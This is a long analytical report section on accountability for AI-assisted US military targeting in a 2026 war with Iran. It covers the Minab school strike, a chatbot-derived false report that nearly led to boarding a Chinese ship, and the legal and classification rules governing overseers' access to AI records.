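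A provision that Jacobs introduced in the House's draft defence bill would require the department to send the Minab report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The department could postpone that deadline by not declaring the investigation complete. The Senate's draft would also compel release of the Minab report and of other investigations into civilian harm.

CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a nearly 400-page, heavily redacted report on an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March, in the war's first days. The Army hasn't published this report either, but officers briefed families of the dead on it in November. The report concerns the defence of an American base, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that the military can prepare a redacted account of events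 from the same week.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The published accounts of Minab contain four possible explanations, each of which would leave different traces.

| Explanation | Data an examiner needs | Finding that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale database | The site's database entry with every edit, the date of the last observation behind it, and the analyst's 2019 note | Maven received the Revolutionary Guard label and passed it on unchanged |
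| Model error | The February version of Maven, every image and file it processed for this site, and its full output | The same version still recommends the building after examiners correct the entry |
| Ignored warning | The text of each warning, the time it was sent, and a list of the accounts that received and opened it | Somebody who could have stopped the strike opened a warning beforehand |
| Rushed approval | The times at which each reviewer opened and closed the file, what they looked at, and the same data for other targets | A recent image was available and nobody opened it |

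If the 2019 note stayed in a separate system that targeting staff never saw, nobody ignored it, and the fault was in how the databases connected. If someone passed it on to those staff, it could be one of the "ignored warnings" in the press reports that O'Connor mentions.

Examiners can compare targets to test whether several explanations are true at once. Suppose staff removed eight of every 100 targets with old entries when they had weeks to check them, but only one in 100 after the order to speed up. Haste would then probably be part of the cause, unless staff had already removed the obvious mistakes.

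Live imagery from between strikes may also matter. A photograph caption in the Fox News article puts two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that is right, any imagery from the interval could show whether someone had a chance to see what the first missile had hit before the second arrived.

Examiners would also have to look beyond Minab, because a single case doesn't show how common stale entries are. They could do this without access to any model. Suppose they drew 200 of the roughly 13,000 Iranian targets at random, checked recent images, and found that six sites had changed use before the strike. They would estimate that 3% of all the targets, or 390 sites, had changed use, with a plausible range of roughly 140 to 830. Some of those sites would still have been lawful targets, but examiners would have a list to investigate.

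### Protected sites missing from training data

If examiners suspect a model error, they need to know whether the model could have recognised a school. An image-recognition model can assign only the labels its developers gave it. If the list contains "barracks", "depot" and "hangar" but not "school", the model will ignore a school or give it the nearest military label. Developers building a model to find weapons have little reason to collect pictures of clinics. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

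The Geneva Conventions provide for hospitals to display the red cross or red crescent as a protective emblem, which attackers must respect. But in a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a three-metre cross on a roof is only ten pixels wide, and dust or shadow can hide it. A thermal camera may not show a painted emblem because it records heat, not colour. An examiner should therefore count how many training images show emblems from above, in poor light and through each type of sensor the force uses. Because an enemy can misuse an emblem, the software should send a site that displays one to a person for checking instead of removing it from the target list.

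Recognising emblems would not have helped in Minab because the conventions provide no emblem for schools. A model would have had to learn to identify schools from murals, pitches and play markings. The UN mission said several such features were publicly visible before the strike.

Errors in reference data can also get into training data. If developers label their images by looking up each building in a target database, a school still listed as a military facility will be labelled as one, and the model learns to associate football pitches with military facilities. Correcting the database afterwards doesn't change the trained model. Examiners can find this problem only if the training set's records include the source of each label.

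Examiners could also test the model directly without the training data. They could show it 1,000 recent images of schools and clinics, including many beside military bases, and count how often it labels the buildings as military. Ordinary accuracy tests could miss these errors because protected buildings next to bases are a tiny share of all buildings.

### The ship that American forces nearly boarded

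In the spring of 2026, during the same war, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, which summarises a CNN investigation, reports that the claim came from a chatbot. An analyst had asked it about intelligence from Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters for American special forces in the Pacific, on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached a false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

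According to BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs*, military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation. CNN's account rests on four unnamed sources, and neither the command nor the Department of Defense has commented publicly. Three senators have asked inspectors general to examine this incident and Minab, but Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use* notes that their statement doesn't independently establish either failure.

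If the press accounts are right, the stored record in Minab was false, and Maven may have processed it correctly. In the ship incident, the chatbot made the error, and the stored intelligence was sound enough to expose it. Checking the source therefore caught the mistake in the ship operation, but it would probably have made things worse in Minab because the main database would have confirmed the false label. Someone there needed a recent image or the note in the other system to see that the label was wrong.

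Officials could also give the ship much more attention than the school. Boarding the ship was a single operation with an obvious risk of conflict with China, and they had time to look again, whereas the school was one of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The evidence does not quite establish that the ship incident was a hallucination, meaning an AI answer with no basis in its sources. According to BOL News, it is still unclear what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have invented the nuclear parts, misread an ambiguous manifest, or repeated a mistake from one of the intercepted signals. To find out which, an examiner would need the manifest, the signals reports, the analyst's questions, the chatbot's full answers and the documents it retrieved. Rerunning the questions would also require the same version of the chatbot, and CNN could not establish even whether it was a commercial or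 government product.

By the time commanders read the report, it no longer showed where its conclusion came from. It looked like any other intelligence report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, which adds that CNN's sources knew of comparable errors before this one. If the report had named the chatbot as the source and linked to the manifest, its first reader could have made the check that officials made with aircraft already in the air.

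## Legal powers of American overseers to demand information

The 2019 note about the school in Minab and the chatbot conversation behind the false report on the Chinese ship may both still be in government files. Congress has passed no law specifically on access to the AI records behind a strike, so overseers have to rely on general powers to read them. Four American overseers have such powers: the Department of Defense's inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the committees of Congress, and a small board that reviews counterterrorism programmes.

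### The inspector general's access right

Section 406 of title 5 of the U.S. Code entitles every inspector general to "timely access" to all records that are available to the department and relate to its programmes. Another law can override this only if it expressly names the inspector general and limits the access. The section also lets an inspector general hire experts and pay private organisations for analysis. The office would probably need such help to replay a language model's recommendation.

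Inspectors general can subpoena documents, data and objects from companies and private individuals, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The Defense inspector general can also compel testimony from witnesses such as a contractor's engineer or a former officer, after giving the attorney general seven days' notice. But inspectors general can't subpoena federal agencies or serving federal employees. If a command refuses to hand over a decision log, the inspector general reports the refusal to the defence secretary. Under a 2022 amendment, an inspector general who still lacks the material 30 days later must notify Congress.

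The right is weaker for records that only another department holds. If the Central Intelligence Agency supplied a report on a target and the Department of Defense kept no copy, the agency would have to help only as far as was practicable and as its legal restrictions allowed.

The Department of Defense's *DOD Office of Inspector General Access to Records and Information* (2024), also called Instruction 7050.03, sets out the procedure for applying the statute. It requires every part of the department to give the inspector general's staff access "regardless of classification", once the inspector general's office has confirmed that they hold the right clearances. Staff must use a separate form to request access to special access programmes. The right of access covers privileged material that the department holds, such as a military lawyer's advice on a strike, but not what an accused officer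 tells a defence lawyer.

The instruction also has the inspector general's staff arrange holds on records due for destruction, which can keep logs from being deleted. If an investigator doesn't request a hold on the first day, the files may be destroyed before a dispute over access is settled.

Only the defence secretary can refuse the inspector general a record on national security grounds. The head of a command who objects to a request has 15 working days to put the objection in writing, and the inspector general then has another 15 to send it to the secretary. The instruction that sets these deadlines gives none for the secretary's answer.

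FAS's *DoD Inspector General Has Unrestricted Access to Classified Info* (2013) reported that an earlier version of the instruction promised "expeditious and unrestricted access". The 2024 version instead uses the statute's word, "timely". The change probably makes little legal difference, since only the secretary could refuse access under either version, but officials who want to delay will find "timely" easier to argue about.

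### What the defence secretary can stop

The secretary's power to refuse comes from section 408, the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* of the Department of Defense. It puts the inspector general under the secretary's "authority, direction, and control" in any audit or investigation that requires information about any of five subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
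- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- criminal investigations related to national security that other parts of the department are still conducting
- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

For these subjects, the secretary can bar the inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation, seeing the information or issuing a subpoena, but must first determine that the ban is necessary to preserve national security interests. Section 408 doesn't provide for an appeal to a court.

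These grounds could cover almost any investigation of AI-assisted targeting. A list of targets for future strikes is plainly part of an operational plan. A list that the force has already used is less plainly part of one, but it may include sites that planners still intend to hit. The ground of "intelligence matters" is even broader, because it has no qualifier such as "sensitive". Maven builds its recommendations from satellite images, intercepted signals and target database entries, all of which are intelligence.

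These grounds are harder to apply to records of how many hours of training Maven's users received, how many people shared a login, or how often a contractor updated the software, because such records contain no intelligence and reveal no plans. The secretary could block access to them only under the last ground, by arguing that disclosure would seriously threaten national security. Because the secretary's control over an investigation depends on the information it requires, an inspector general could open two investigations, one into the system's management and users and the other into particular strikes. A secretary who stopped the strike investigation would have no obvious basis for stopping the other.

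When a secretary uses the power, the inspector general must report it to the armed services and other committees within 30 days, and the secretary must send them the reasons within a further 30. If everybody took the full time allowed, Congress would receive the reasons 102 days after the original request, plus however long the secretary took to decide. The reporting duty applies when the secretary "exercises any power" under the section, so a secretary who only suggested that an inspector general delay an investigation might claim that the duty did not apply.

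### The Government Accountability Office

GAO's auditors work for Congress, so the defence secretary has no authority over their investigations. Their right of access comes from section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*. Under this section, agencies must give the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, the information he requires about their activities and let him inspect their records.

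If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who has 20 days to describe the record and explain the refusal. The Comptroller General can then file a report with the president, Congress and others, and can sue 20 days after filing it. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed GAO's suit for records of Vice President Cheney's energy task force because the Comptroller General lacked standing. In 2017 Congress amended the law to direct courts to recognise the Comptroller General's power to sue.

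Section 716 bars the Comptroller General from suing over a record if it relates to activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or if another statute exempts it. The president or the budget director can also block a suit by certifying that the record falls under the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions for privileged or law enforcement material and that its disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. A suit isn't barred just because a record is classified or concerns an operational plan.

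The intelligence exception stops GAO from suing, but it doesn't forbid agencies to cooperate. The Department of Defense's *Government Accountability Office (GAO) and Comptroller General Requests for Access to Records* (2009) says that officials shouldn't deny intelligence "categorically" and may give it to auditors who need it. Requests for operational plans, or information about possible future operations, go through the Joint Staff to the department's policy office, which has 21 days to decide. GAO can appeal to the head of the same office, who has another 14 days. The two stages add up to 35 days, on top of the 40 that GAO needs before it can sue.

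Intelligence agencies follow stricter rules. ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), a directive from the office that coordinates those agencies, generally directs them to provide finished intelligence they have already distributed, but to withhold information for audits of core activities, which include collection, analysis and analytical techniques. They must never provide information on sources and methods. If an intelligence agency, instead of a military headquarters, had produced the false report on the Chinese ship, GAO could probably have obtained the report. But the chatbot conversation behind it might well have counted as an analytical technique, which would have left the auditors without evidence of how the chatbot reached the false conclusion.

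Congress ordered this directive in 2010 after GAO complained that the agencies were resisting its work. In a submission to House appropriators, McClanahan quotes the head of GAO at the time, who said this resistance had "greatly impeded" its work for the intelligence committees. McClanahan notes that Congress left it to the director of national intelligence to write the access rules, so the people GAO had complained about decided how much it could see.

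The table applies the two statutes to the kinds of evidence described in earlier sections. No court has ruled on these cases, so the entries are interpretations of the statutes.

| Record | Could the defence secretary stop the inspector general? | Could GAO sue for it? |
|---|---|---|
| List of targets drawn up before a war | Yes, as a sensitive operational plan | Perhaps, though officials could argue that the list is itself an intelligence record |
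| Satellite images, intercepts and target database entries | Yes, as intelligence matters | Probably not |
| Decision log of a past strike | Probably, because it contains or cites intelligence | Perhaps for the times and names of approvals, probably not for the inputs |
| Military lawyer's advice on a strike | Only if reading it requires information about plans or intelligence | Not if the president or the budget director certifies it |
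| Model versions, thresholds and test results | Only as a serious threat to national security | Probably |
| Users' training and staffing records | Hard to justify | Yes |

GAO's published work suggests that the lower rows are easier in practice. Its auditors found that the Pentagon office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). An earlier GAO audit, reported by MeriTalk, found that the department's own office for overseeing intelligence activities had made more than 100 findings and recommendations in five years but didn't track what had happened to all of them, and that it had stopped inspecting individual units in 2022. GAO could therefore examine how the department supervises its intelligence work, but MeriTalk's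 account doesn't show that the auditors saw the intelligence itself.

### Congress

Any member of Congress can write to the defence secretary, but only a committee, or a chair acting on its behalf, can issue a subpoena. The majority party chairs every committee and can outvote the minority. The minority's senior member, called the ranking member, can ask for records and publicise a refusal. An old law lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency without the majority's support, but the courts have never settled whether the members can enforce such a request.

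Democrats spent 2026 in the minority, so they could not compel answers to their questions about military AI. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren noted in a letter to Hegseth that one stated purpose was to "augment warfighter decision-making" (Warren, 2026). In passages quoted in MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms*, she complained that the department had ignored earlier congressional requests for the terms and had disclosed only that the companies allowed all "lawful operational use". Neither the department nor the companies, to which she also wrote, had to answer, and the White House did not have to answer the letter that Raskin and Garcia sent it in October.

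The minority does have one enforceable right that could help. Under a 2008 law printed in the notes to the U.S. Code, the chair or ranking member of certain committees can demand a full, unredacted copy of a completed contract audit that contains significant findings, and the department must supply it within 14 days. An audit of a targeting contract would mostly cover costs, but it could show which services the government paid for, such as checking how old the data is.

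Other laws require disclosure to Congress without a subpoena. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, but the report covers the reasons, the legal authority and the expected scope, not how anyone chose the targets. Defence acts for 2020 and 2025 also provide for congressional oversight of execute orders, the documents by which a secretary or commander starts an operation. In September 2025 the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, Roger Wicker, and its ranking member, Jack Reed, had to write to Hegseth to request the orders behind operations against drug cartels. They released that letter and another from October. A notification duty can't be relied on by itself if a chairman from the president's own party has to ask publicly for documents the law already gives him access to.

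In February 2026, during the department's dispute with Anthropic, Common Cause (2026) and two other civil society groups asked the leaders of the armed services, intelligence and House oversight committees to use their stronger tools. The groups wanted Hegseth to testify and the committees to obtain the department's communications with four AI companies. They also asked for a recurring report on which AI capabilities run in classified systems and under what usage policies. Such a report would give overseers something like the inventory they lack. If Congress required it by law, the requirement would remain in force after a change of majority.

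Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. If the parties keep their senior members in place, the ranking members who signed this year's letters will chair the committees that received no answers. They could subpoena the Minab report, the pre-strike estimate of civilian harm or the edit history of the school's database entry, and call the officers who approved the target to testify.

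A subpoena doesn't guarantee the documents. A chamber can vote to hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has usually declined when the official was withholding material on the president's orders. The House can also sue, but that takes time. It sued in August 2019 to make Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, testify, and he did so only in June 2021, after a settlement. A new House that sued over Minab might not see the records before the next election. It may get them faster by refusing money for a programme until the Pentagon produces its logs, but that requires the Senate's agreement and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

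### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress set up the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board after the 9/11 Commission recommended it. The board reviews the executive branch's counterterrorism actions and whether they are balanced against privacy and civil liberties. The U.S. Code's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* section entitles it to all relevant records from any agency, including classified ones "consistent with applicable law", and to interviews with officials. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the board reports this to the agency's head, who "shall ensure" that the board gets whatever it determines to be necessary. The statute contains no power like the defence secretary's power to stop the inspector general.

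The board has weaker powers over private companies. To get a subpoena, a majority of its members must ask the attorney general, who has 30 days to issue it or explain why not. An attorney general who refuses must also tell the judiciary committees. The board has no right to information about covert action.

The board's counterterrorism remit is also a poor fit for targeting. A strike on an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base might count as counterterrorism, since the United States lists the Guard as a terrorist organisation, but boarding a Chinese ship probably would not. Even for the strike, the board would examine privacy and civil liberties, but the central issue in Minab was whether anyone had checked whether a building was a school.

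Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, a Biden-era article, proposes that Congress either expand the board's mandate to all AI in national security systems or create a similar new body. Members would serve full time and include experts in computer science. They would have an express right of access to a system's underlying data, its training and testing, and the model itself. A senior official in each agency would have to notify the overseers of every existing or proposed national security AI system. The overseers could recommend that an agency stop using a system.

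The notification duty may be the most useful part, because the overseer would learn about small systems that no committee has heard of. But the proposal's focus on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties would leave out foreign civilians near a target. Congress would have to add civilian harm to the mandate if it wanted the body to review strikes.

Resources would be another problem. In 2023 the board had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist, to oversee counterterrorism work that cost an estimated $175 billion in 2018. It had published eight reports and four follow-up assessments since its creation. Only the chair worked full time, and vacancies had often left the board without the three members it needs for a quorum.

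The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum again in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members and left one Republican. The president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them, so an administration that doesn't want to hear from the board can leave the seats empty. A new AI authority with the same structure would have the same weakness, even with a broad legal right to information.

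### The Maven evaluation and the senators' letter

On 10 February 2026, 18 days before the first strikes on Iran, the inspector general completed a joint evaluation of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the armed forces with satellite imagery and maps, had integrated Maven. The report is classified, but its title, number and date appear in a 29 June memo, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). DoW stands for Department of War, the Defense Department's secondary title.

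The evaluation shows that the access right can work, since auditors learned enough about an intelligence agency's use of Maven to write a report and the secretary evidently didn't stop them. But because the report is classified, outsiders can't learn whether it dealt with old data, which would matter a great deal after Minab. By contrast, the inspector general's May 2026 evaluation of the department's work on civilian harm is public in redacted form, and Crow and Warren cited it page by page in a letter to Hegseth. A redacted version of the Maven report might reveal little about the system's accuracy, but it could at least show how many recommendations the auditors made.

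Some of those recommendations were probably still open in June, because the follow-up will check the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports, including the Maven one. Of the other four, one covers language technology in the defence intelligence agencies, one covers how the department governs and buys AI, and two cover quantum technologies. The auditors plan to work at the department's offices for research, personnel and information technology and at the geospatial agency, though they may add other places. CENTCOM, which selected the targets in Iran, is not on the list. The evaluation could therefore show whether officials fixed the problems identified in February, but it won't show how much Maven influenced any strike unless the auditors widen it.

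In September 2026 Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence and armed services committees and on the subcommittee that funds defence, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to examine the Minab strike and the ship incident. They also wanted investigators to find out whether other significant failures of AI-enabled targeting had gone undisclosed, and to publish more of their findings (Gulf News; IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 22 September 2026).

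On paper, section 406 already gave the inspectors general most of the access that the senators requested. Only the secretary can take it away from the Defense inspector general, under section 408, so the senators were in effect asking Hegseth to promise not to use that section. Their letter couldn't oblige him to, nor could it oblige an inspector general to open an investigation, which the statute leaves to the inspector general's own judgement. The request to look for undisclosed failures was probably the most valuable part of the letter, because investigators who examine only Minab and the ship will learn about two cases that journalists had already found.

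### Dismissals, complaints and lost databases

An inspector general's right of access is useful only if the inspector general wants to use it. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities", according to *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen. One was Robert Storch of the Department of Defense, who had approved Instruction 7050.03 ten weeks earlier. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In September 2025 a federal judge found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general who had sued. The law therefore constrains dismissals less than its text suggests, since a president can break it and still remove an inspector general.

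The Defense inspector general's staff also shrank by 13.8%, from 1,874 in 2024 to 1,616 in 2026, according to Pasternak's figures from federal personnel data. Over the same period, the Defense Department's use of AI grew very quickly.

Despite these losses, the office published a finding in December 2025, under an acting head, that Hegseth himself had broken department policy by sharing highly sensitive military plans over the messaging app Signal (NHPR, *Senator Warner calls for Defense Secretary Hegseth's resignation after classified strike briefing*, 2025). Section 408 arguably covered that investigation because it concerned operational plans, yet the report came out. This is the best recent evidence that the power to block investigations is not a veto in practice. But the subject was already public because a journalist had been in the chat. A secretary would face much less criticism for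 stopping an investigation of a system that few people know about.

Platte Moring has since taken over as inspector general. In a June 2026 letter, the senior Republican senator Chuck Grassley accused Moring's office of taking positions "antithetical to the purpose and spirit" of inspectors general (Grassley 2026). Grassley had been investigating a cloud computing contract, and he took a reply from Moring's deputy to mean that his committee had no business overseeing the department. The dispute isn't about AI, and the letter gives only Grassley's side. But if he is right, committees may find it harder to learn what the inspector general has found about Maven.

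Investigators also rely on insiders to tell them where to look. Staff of the geospatial agency and other defence intelligence agencies can take urgent concerns to the Defense inspector general under the U.S. Code, so an analyst who knew that Maven was using old records could report it there. In September 2025, however, Hegseth ordered changes to how the military handles complaints. House Oversight Democrats (2025) object that his memo requires a credibility assessment within seven working days and written updates, including next steps, to the person under investigation every 14 days. The memo also bars investigations of complaints filed more than a year after the event, unless compelling new evidence appears.

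Under the ordinary rule, an officer who saw a warning on the day of the Minab strike and kept quiet would have until the end of February 2027 to complain. If the department keeps withholding its own report, potential witnesses may not learn that what they saw was important until after that deadline. The lawmakers asked Hegseth how far the memo applies to the various inspectors general, because this was unclear.

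A department can deny an overseer access without formally refusing it, as a dispute at the Department of Homeland Security shows. In a letter to Congress that Public Citizen dates to 2 March 2026, the department's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, complained that it had "systematically obstructed" his office and had revoked or denied its access to at least eight databases. He wrote that one refusal was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. The previous month, the department's general counsel had asked for a list of the office's open audits and investigations and had suggested that the secretary could shut investigations down.

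Cuffari had the same right under section 406 as the Defense inspector general. He couldn't subpoena his own department, so his remedy was to complain to Congress. House Oversight Democrats (2025) had warned the previous August that losing experienced staff and timely access to information would create "blind spots" in the work of inspectors general.

The same tactic would work especially well on a targeting platform. Auditors with their own accounts on Maven could search its records for targets with old images, or for approvals that took less than a minute. Without accounts, they would have to ask the system's staff to export files and would get only the ones they knew to ask for.

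## Classification rules that block or narrow access

An inspector with a Top Secret clearance and a Maven account could open a target file and still find part of the evidence missing. A clearance sets the highest classification level a person may read. Other rules determine which documents within that limit the person may see, and a different official, sometimes in a foreign government, controls access under each rule.

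Most of the American rules come from *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets out how agencies classify and share secret information. A president can rewrite the order without Congress, but it ranks below a statute, so on paper it can't cancel an inspector general's right to the department's records under section 406. Presidents can argue, however, that their power over classified information comes mainly from the Constitution, as the Supreme Court wrote in a 1988 case about a naval base worker whom the Navy had refused a clearance. The courts have never settled how far Congress can limit that power.

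### Need-to-know

The order lets the executive branch decide who has a need to know, and the need must be for "specific classified information". Oversight counts as an authorised government function, so an inspector investigating one strike should qualify for the file on that strike.

A rule that grants access only for a "specific" need causes trouble for anyone reviewing a whole system. To estimate an error rate, an inspector has to draw, say, 500 of 13,000 nominations at random, and can't explain why any one of them matters more than another. The best answer is to define the need as the whole sample, because a random sample no longer gives a reliable error rate once officials remove files from it. If they withheld 25 of the 500, all of them mistakes, and the other 475 contained ten more, the inspector would report an error rate of 2.1% when the true figure for the sample was 7%.

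### Special access programmes

A special access programme has its own list of permitted people, and a security clearance alone is not enough to get on it. Only a few senior officials, including the defence secretary, can create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to particular information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level won't protect it. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) limits each list to the minimum number of people necessary, but it allows someone to be added for contributing to "program execution or oversight".

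The procedure restricts an inspector more than the policy does. Under the department's Instruction 5205.11 (2024), someone already in the programme must nominate a newcomer, and a designated official then approves or refuses the nomination. Newcomers also sign a separate secrecy agreement and accept random polygraph tests. Some programmes are "unacknowledged", meaning their existence is also secret, so an inspector who has never heard of one can't ask anyone in it for a nomination.

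The department's Special Access Program Central Office oversees all special access programmes and keeps a single record of who has access to each. Every year the deputy secretary approves a list of positions whose holders can see all the programmes. The instruction doesn't name the positions, but an inspector general on the list could find out whether any programme supplied data to a targeting system, and then request access to that programme.

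GAO's auditors get access project by project, usually after the central office has consulted the leaders of the defence committees. Members of those committees can see every programme in their committee's field except the waived ones. One staff member per party on each committee can have the same access, but legislators' personal staff can't get any. A member of another committee, such as Judiciary, needs the central office's approval, and if a defence committee leader objects, the secretary or deputy secretary decides.

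Waived programmes are the most closely held. Section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code allows the defence secretary to leave information out of regular reports to Congress if including it would harm national security. The secretary must then give it to the chair and ranking member of each defence committee, which FAS counts as eight legislators. The 2024 instruction also gives access to the committees' staff directors and one security manager per committee, and to the leaders of the intelligence committees for programmes in their field. Anyone else needs approval from the secretary or the deputy. If a targeting model were part of a waived programme, the legislators who knew about it could question officials, but they couldn't ask a computer scientist on their staff to test the answers without that approval. Title 10 provides a similar waiver for "alternative compensatory control measures",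 a parallel system of extra restrictions.

Insiders are expected to report through the same central office. Contractors need its approval to show programme material to a legislator, and department employees have to notify it when they brief Congress.

Some overseers have a formal right to get past these barriers. FAS reported in 2017 that a new directive gave the department's own intelligence overseers "complete and unrestricted access", including to special access programmes. Executive Order 13526 also grants access to the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees classification, although agencies can exclude the director's staff in extremely sensitive cases. The Air Force left that office's authority out of its 2017 policy on special access programmes. According to FAS, the director, Mark Bradley, called this an error. The omission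 was serious because programme staff are more likely to follow their own service's policy than an executive order.

### Originator control and the third-party rule

Originator control lets the agency that produced a piece of classified information decide who else gets it. It applies only if the agency has marked the document as requiring its permission to share. Without the mark, another agency that holds the document can pass it on to anyone with the clearance and a need to know. The order treats the whole Department of Defense as one agency, except that sharing information about intelligence sources and methods has to follow the director of national intelligence's rules.

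Suppose the Central Intelligence Agency marks a report on a building so that passing it on requires the CIA's consent, and the Department of Defense keeps a copy. The marking then conflicts with the Defense inspector general's statutory right of access. The statute should prevail, and because the inspector general works inside the department, giving that office the report arguably doesn't count as passing it on. But the CIA could respond by sending the department fewer reports. An independent commission would be in a much weaker position, because it would need consent for every marked document unless the law that created it provided otherwise.

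Under the third-party rule, the consent must come from a foreign government. The rule rests on agreements between intelligence services, and Executive Order 13526 supports it by presuming that any unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information damages national security. Instruction 5205.11 is stricter for a partner's special access material: all American personnel need the foreign government's approval to see it, unless that government has delegated the decision to the central office.

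Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has considered whether the third-party rule can keep information from cleared overseers. A parliamentary committee wanted to see lists of search terms that the US National Security Agency had given Germany's foreign intelligence service. The government refused because the United States had not consented, and let a special investigator read the lists instead. In 2016 the court sided with the government because breaking the rule could damage intelligence cooperation. In 2020, in a case about the service's foreign surveillance, the court held that the rule must not prevent independent legal oversight. It expected the government to arrange its agreements with partners so that overseers don't count as third parties. This is a good model because partners accept the condition before they share anything.

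### Harmless records that become secret when combined

Classification by compilation means classifying a collection of items that are each unclassified. The order allows this only if the collection reveals a relationship that the separate items don't show and that itself qualifies for classification. An official with classification authority makes that judgement, either directly or by approving a guide that contains it.

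Logs may be classified as a collection even when each entry is harmless on its own, such as a login at 02:14, the date of a software update or the number of people on a night shift. A year of such entries could show that a targeting cell has three people on duty before dawn and makes more mistakes in the week after each update. An enemy could use this to decide when to move its launchers.

Compilation therefore affects the records that looked easiest to obtain, such as training hours, shared logins and update schedules. Cleared inspectors and GAO can still see them, because their access rights cover classified records, but they must store and analyse the data on secure systems and can't simply publish their results. The order partly remedies this by directing classifiers to put small amounts of classified material in a separate annex whenever practicable. An audit office could then publish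 how often staff accept recommendations and keep the shift patterns in the annex.

The public may still be unable to see records that do not meet the compilation test. In June 2026 the department proposed legislation that would let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" from people who request records, CBS News reported.

### Executive privilege and state secrets

Executive privilege lets a president withhold confidential communications with advisers from Congress or the courts. A security clearance does not overcome the privilege, which protects candid advice rather than secret facts. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to order President Nixon to give the Senate's Watergate committee his tapes, because the committee had not shown that they were "demonstrably critical" to its work. A committee seeking President Trump's reported conversations with Grok could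 face the same test. No court seems to have decided whether a chatbot counts as an adviser.

The privilege fits a targeting cell's decision log poorly, because the cell's staff don't write the log to advise the president. It also gives the department little basis for refusing access to its own inspector general, who is part of the executive branch.

The state secrets privilege applies only in lawsuits. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence is excluded. Sometimes this ends the whole case, because one side can't argue it without the secret. A security clearance doesn't entitle a plaintiff's lawyer to see the evidence, since the government can still decide that the lawyer has no need to know it.

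Judges may also accept a secrecy claim without examining the evidence. In the leading case, decided in 1953, the widows of three civilian engineers had sued over the crash of an Air Force bomber that was testing secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's secrecy claim although no judge had read the accident report. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures and gave no details of the equipment. The widows' side alleged fraud, but an appeals court rejected this in 2005, partly because facts about the bomber itself could have been sensitive in the 1950s.

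A family that sued over a strike would probably lose before the state secrets privilege mattered, because American judges treat targeting as a political question. The Justice Department partly recognised the gap in court review in a 2009 policy that called for referring credible allegations of wrongdoing to an inspector general when the privilege kept them out of court. For classified systems, the inspector general may therefore be the only outsider who reads the evidence.

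### What AI changes

A commercial model trained on public data isn't classified, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. That may change once developers fine-tune the model on classified material. Derivative classification, the process by which new documents take on the markings of their sources, covers "generating in new form" information that is already classified. Models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data, so there is a good argument that the weights are such a new form. But nobody can see a satellite photograph by reading the weights, and many models reveal very little about any single training image. The order predates this question and doesn't mention models.

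A cautious official will classify a model at the level of its most highly classified training data. If 200 of 50,000 training images are Top Secret, an inspector would need a Top Secret clearance even to test the model on an ordinary photograph of a school. If one image came from a special access programme, the inspector might need to join that programme too. Developers could ease this by keeping a second version trained without the restricted images, though it might behave differently from the one in use.

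The same inheritance applies to outputs. Someone who derives a report from several classified documents must include a list of them, which overseers could use to trace the report's sources. If the false report about the Chinese ship drew on more than one classified document, the analyst who used the chatbot was required to list them.

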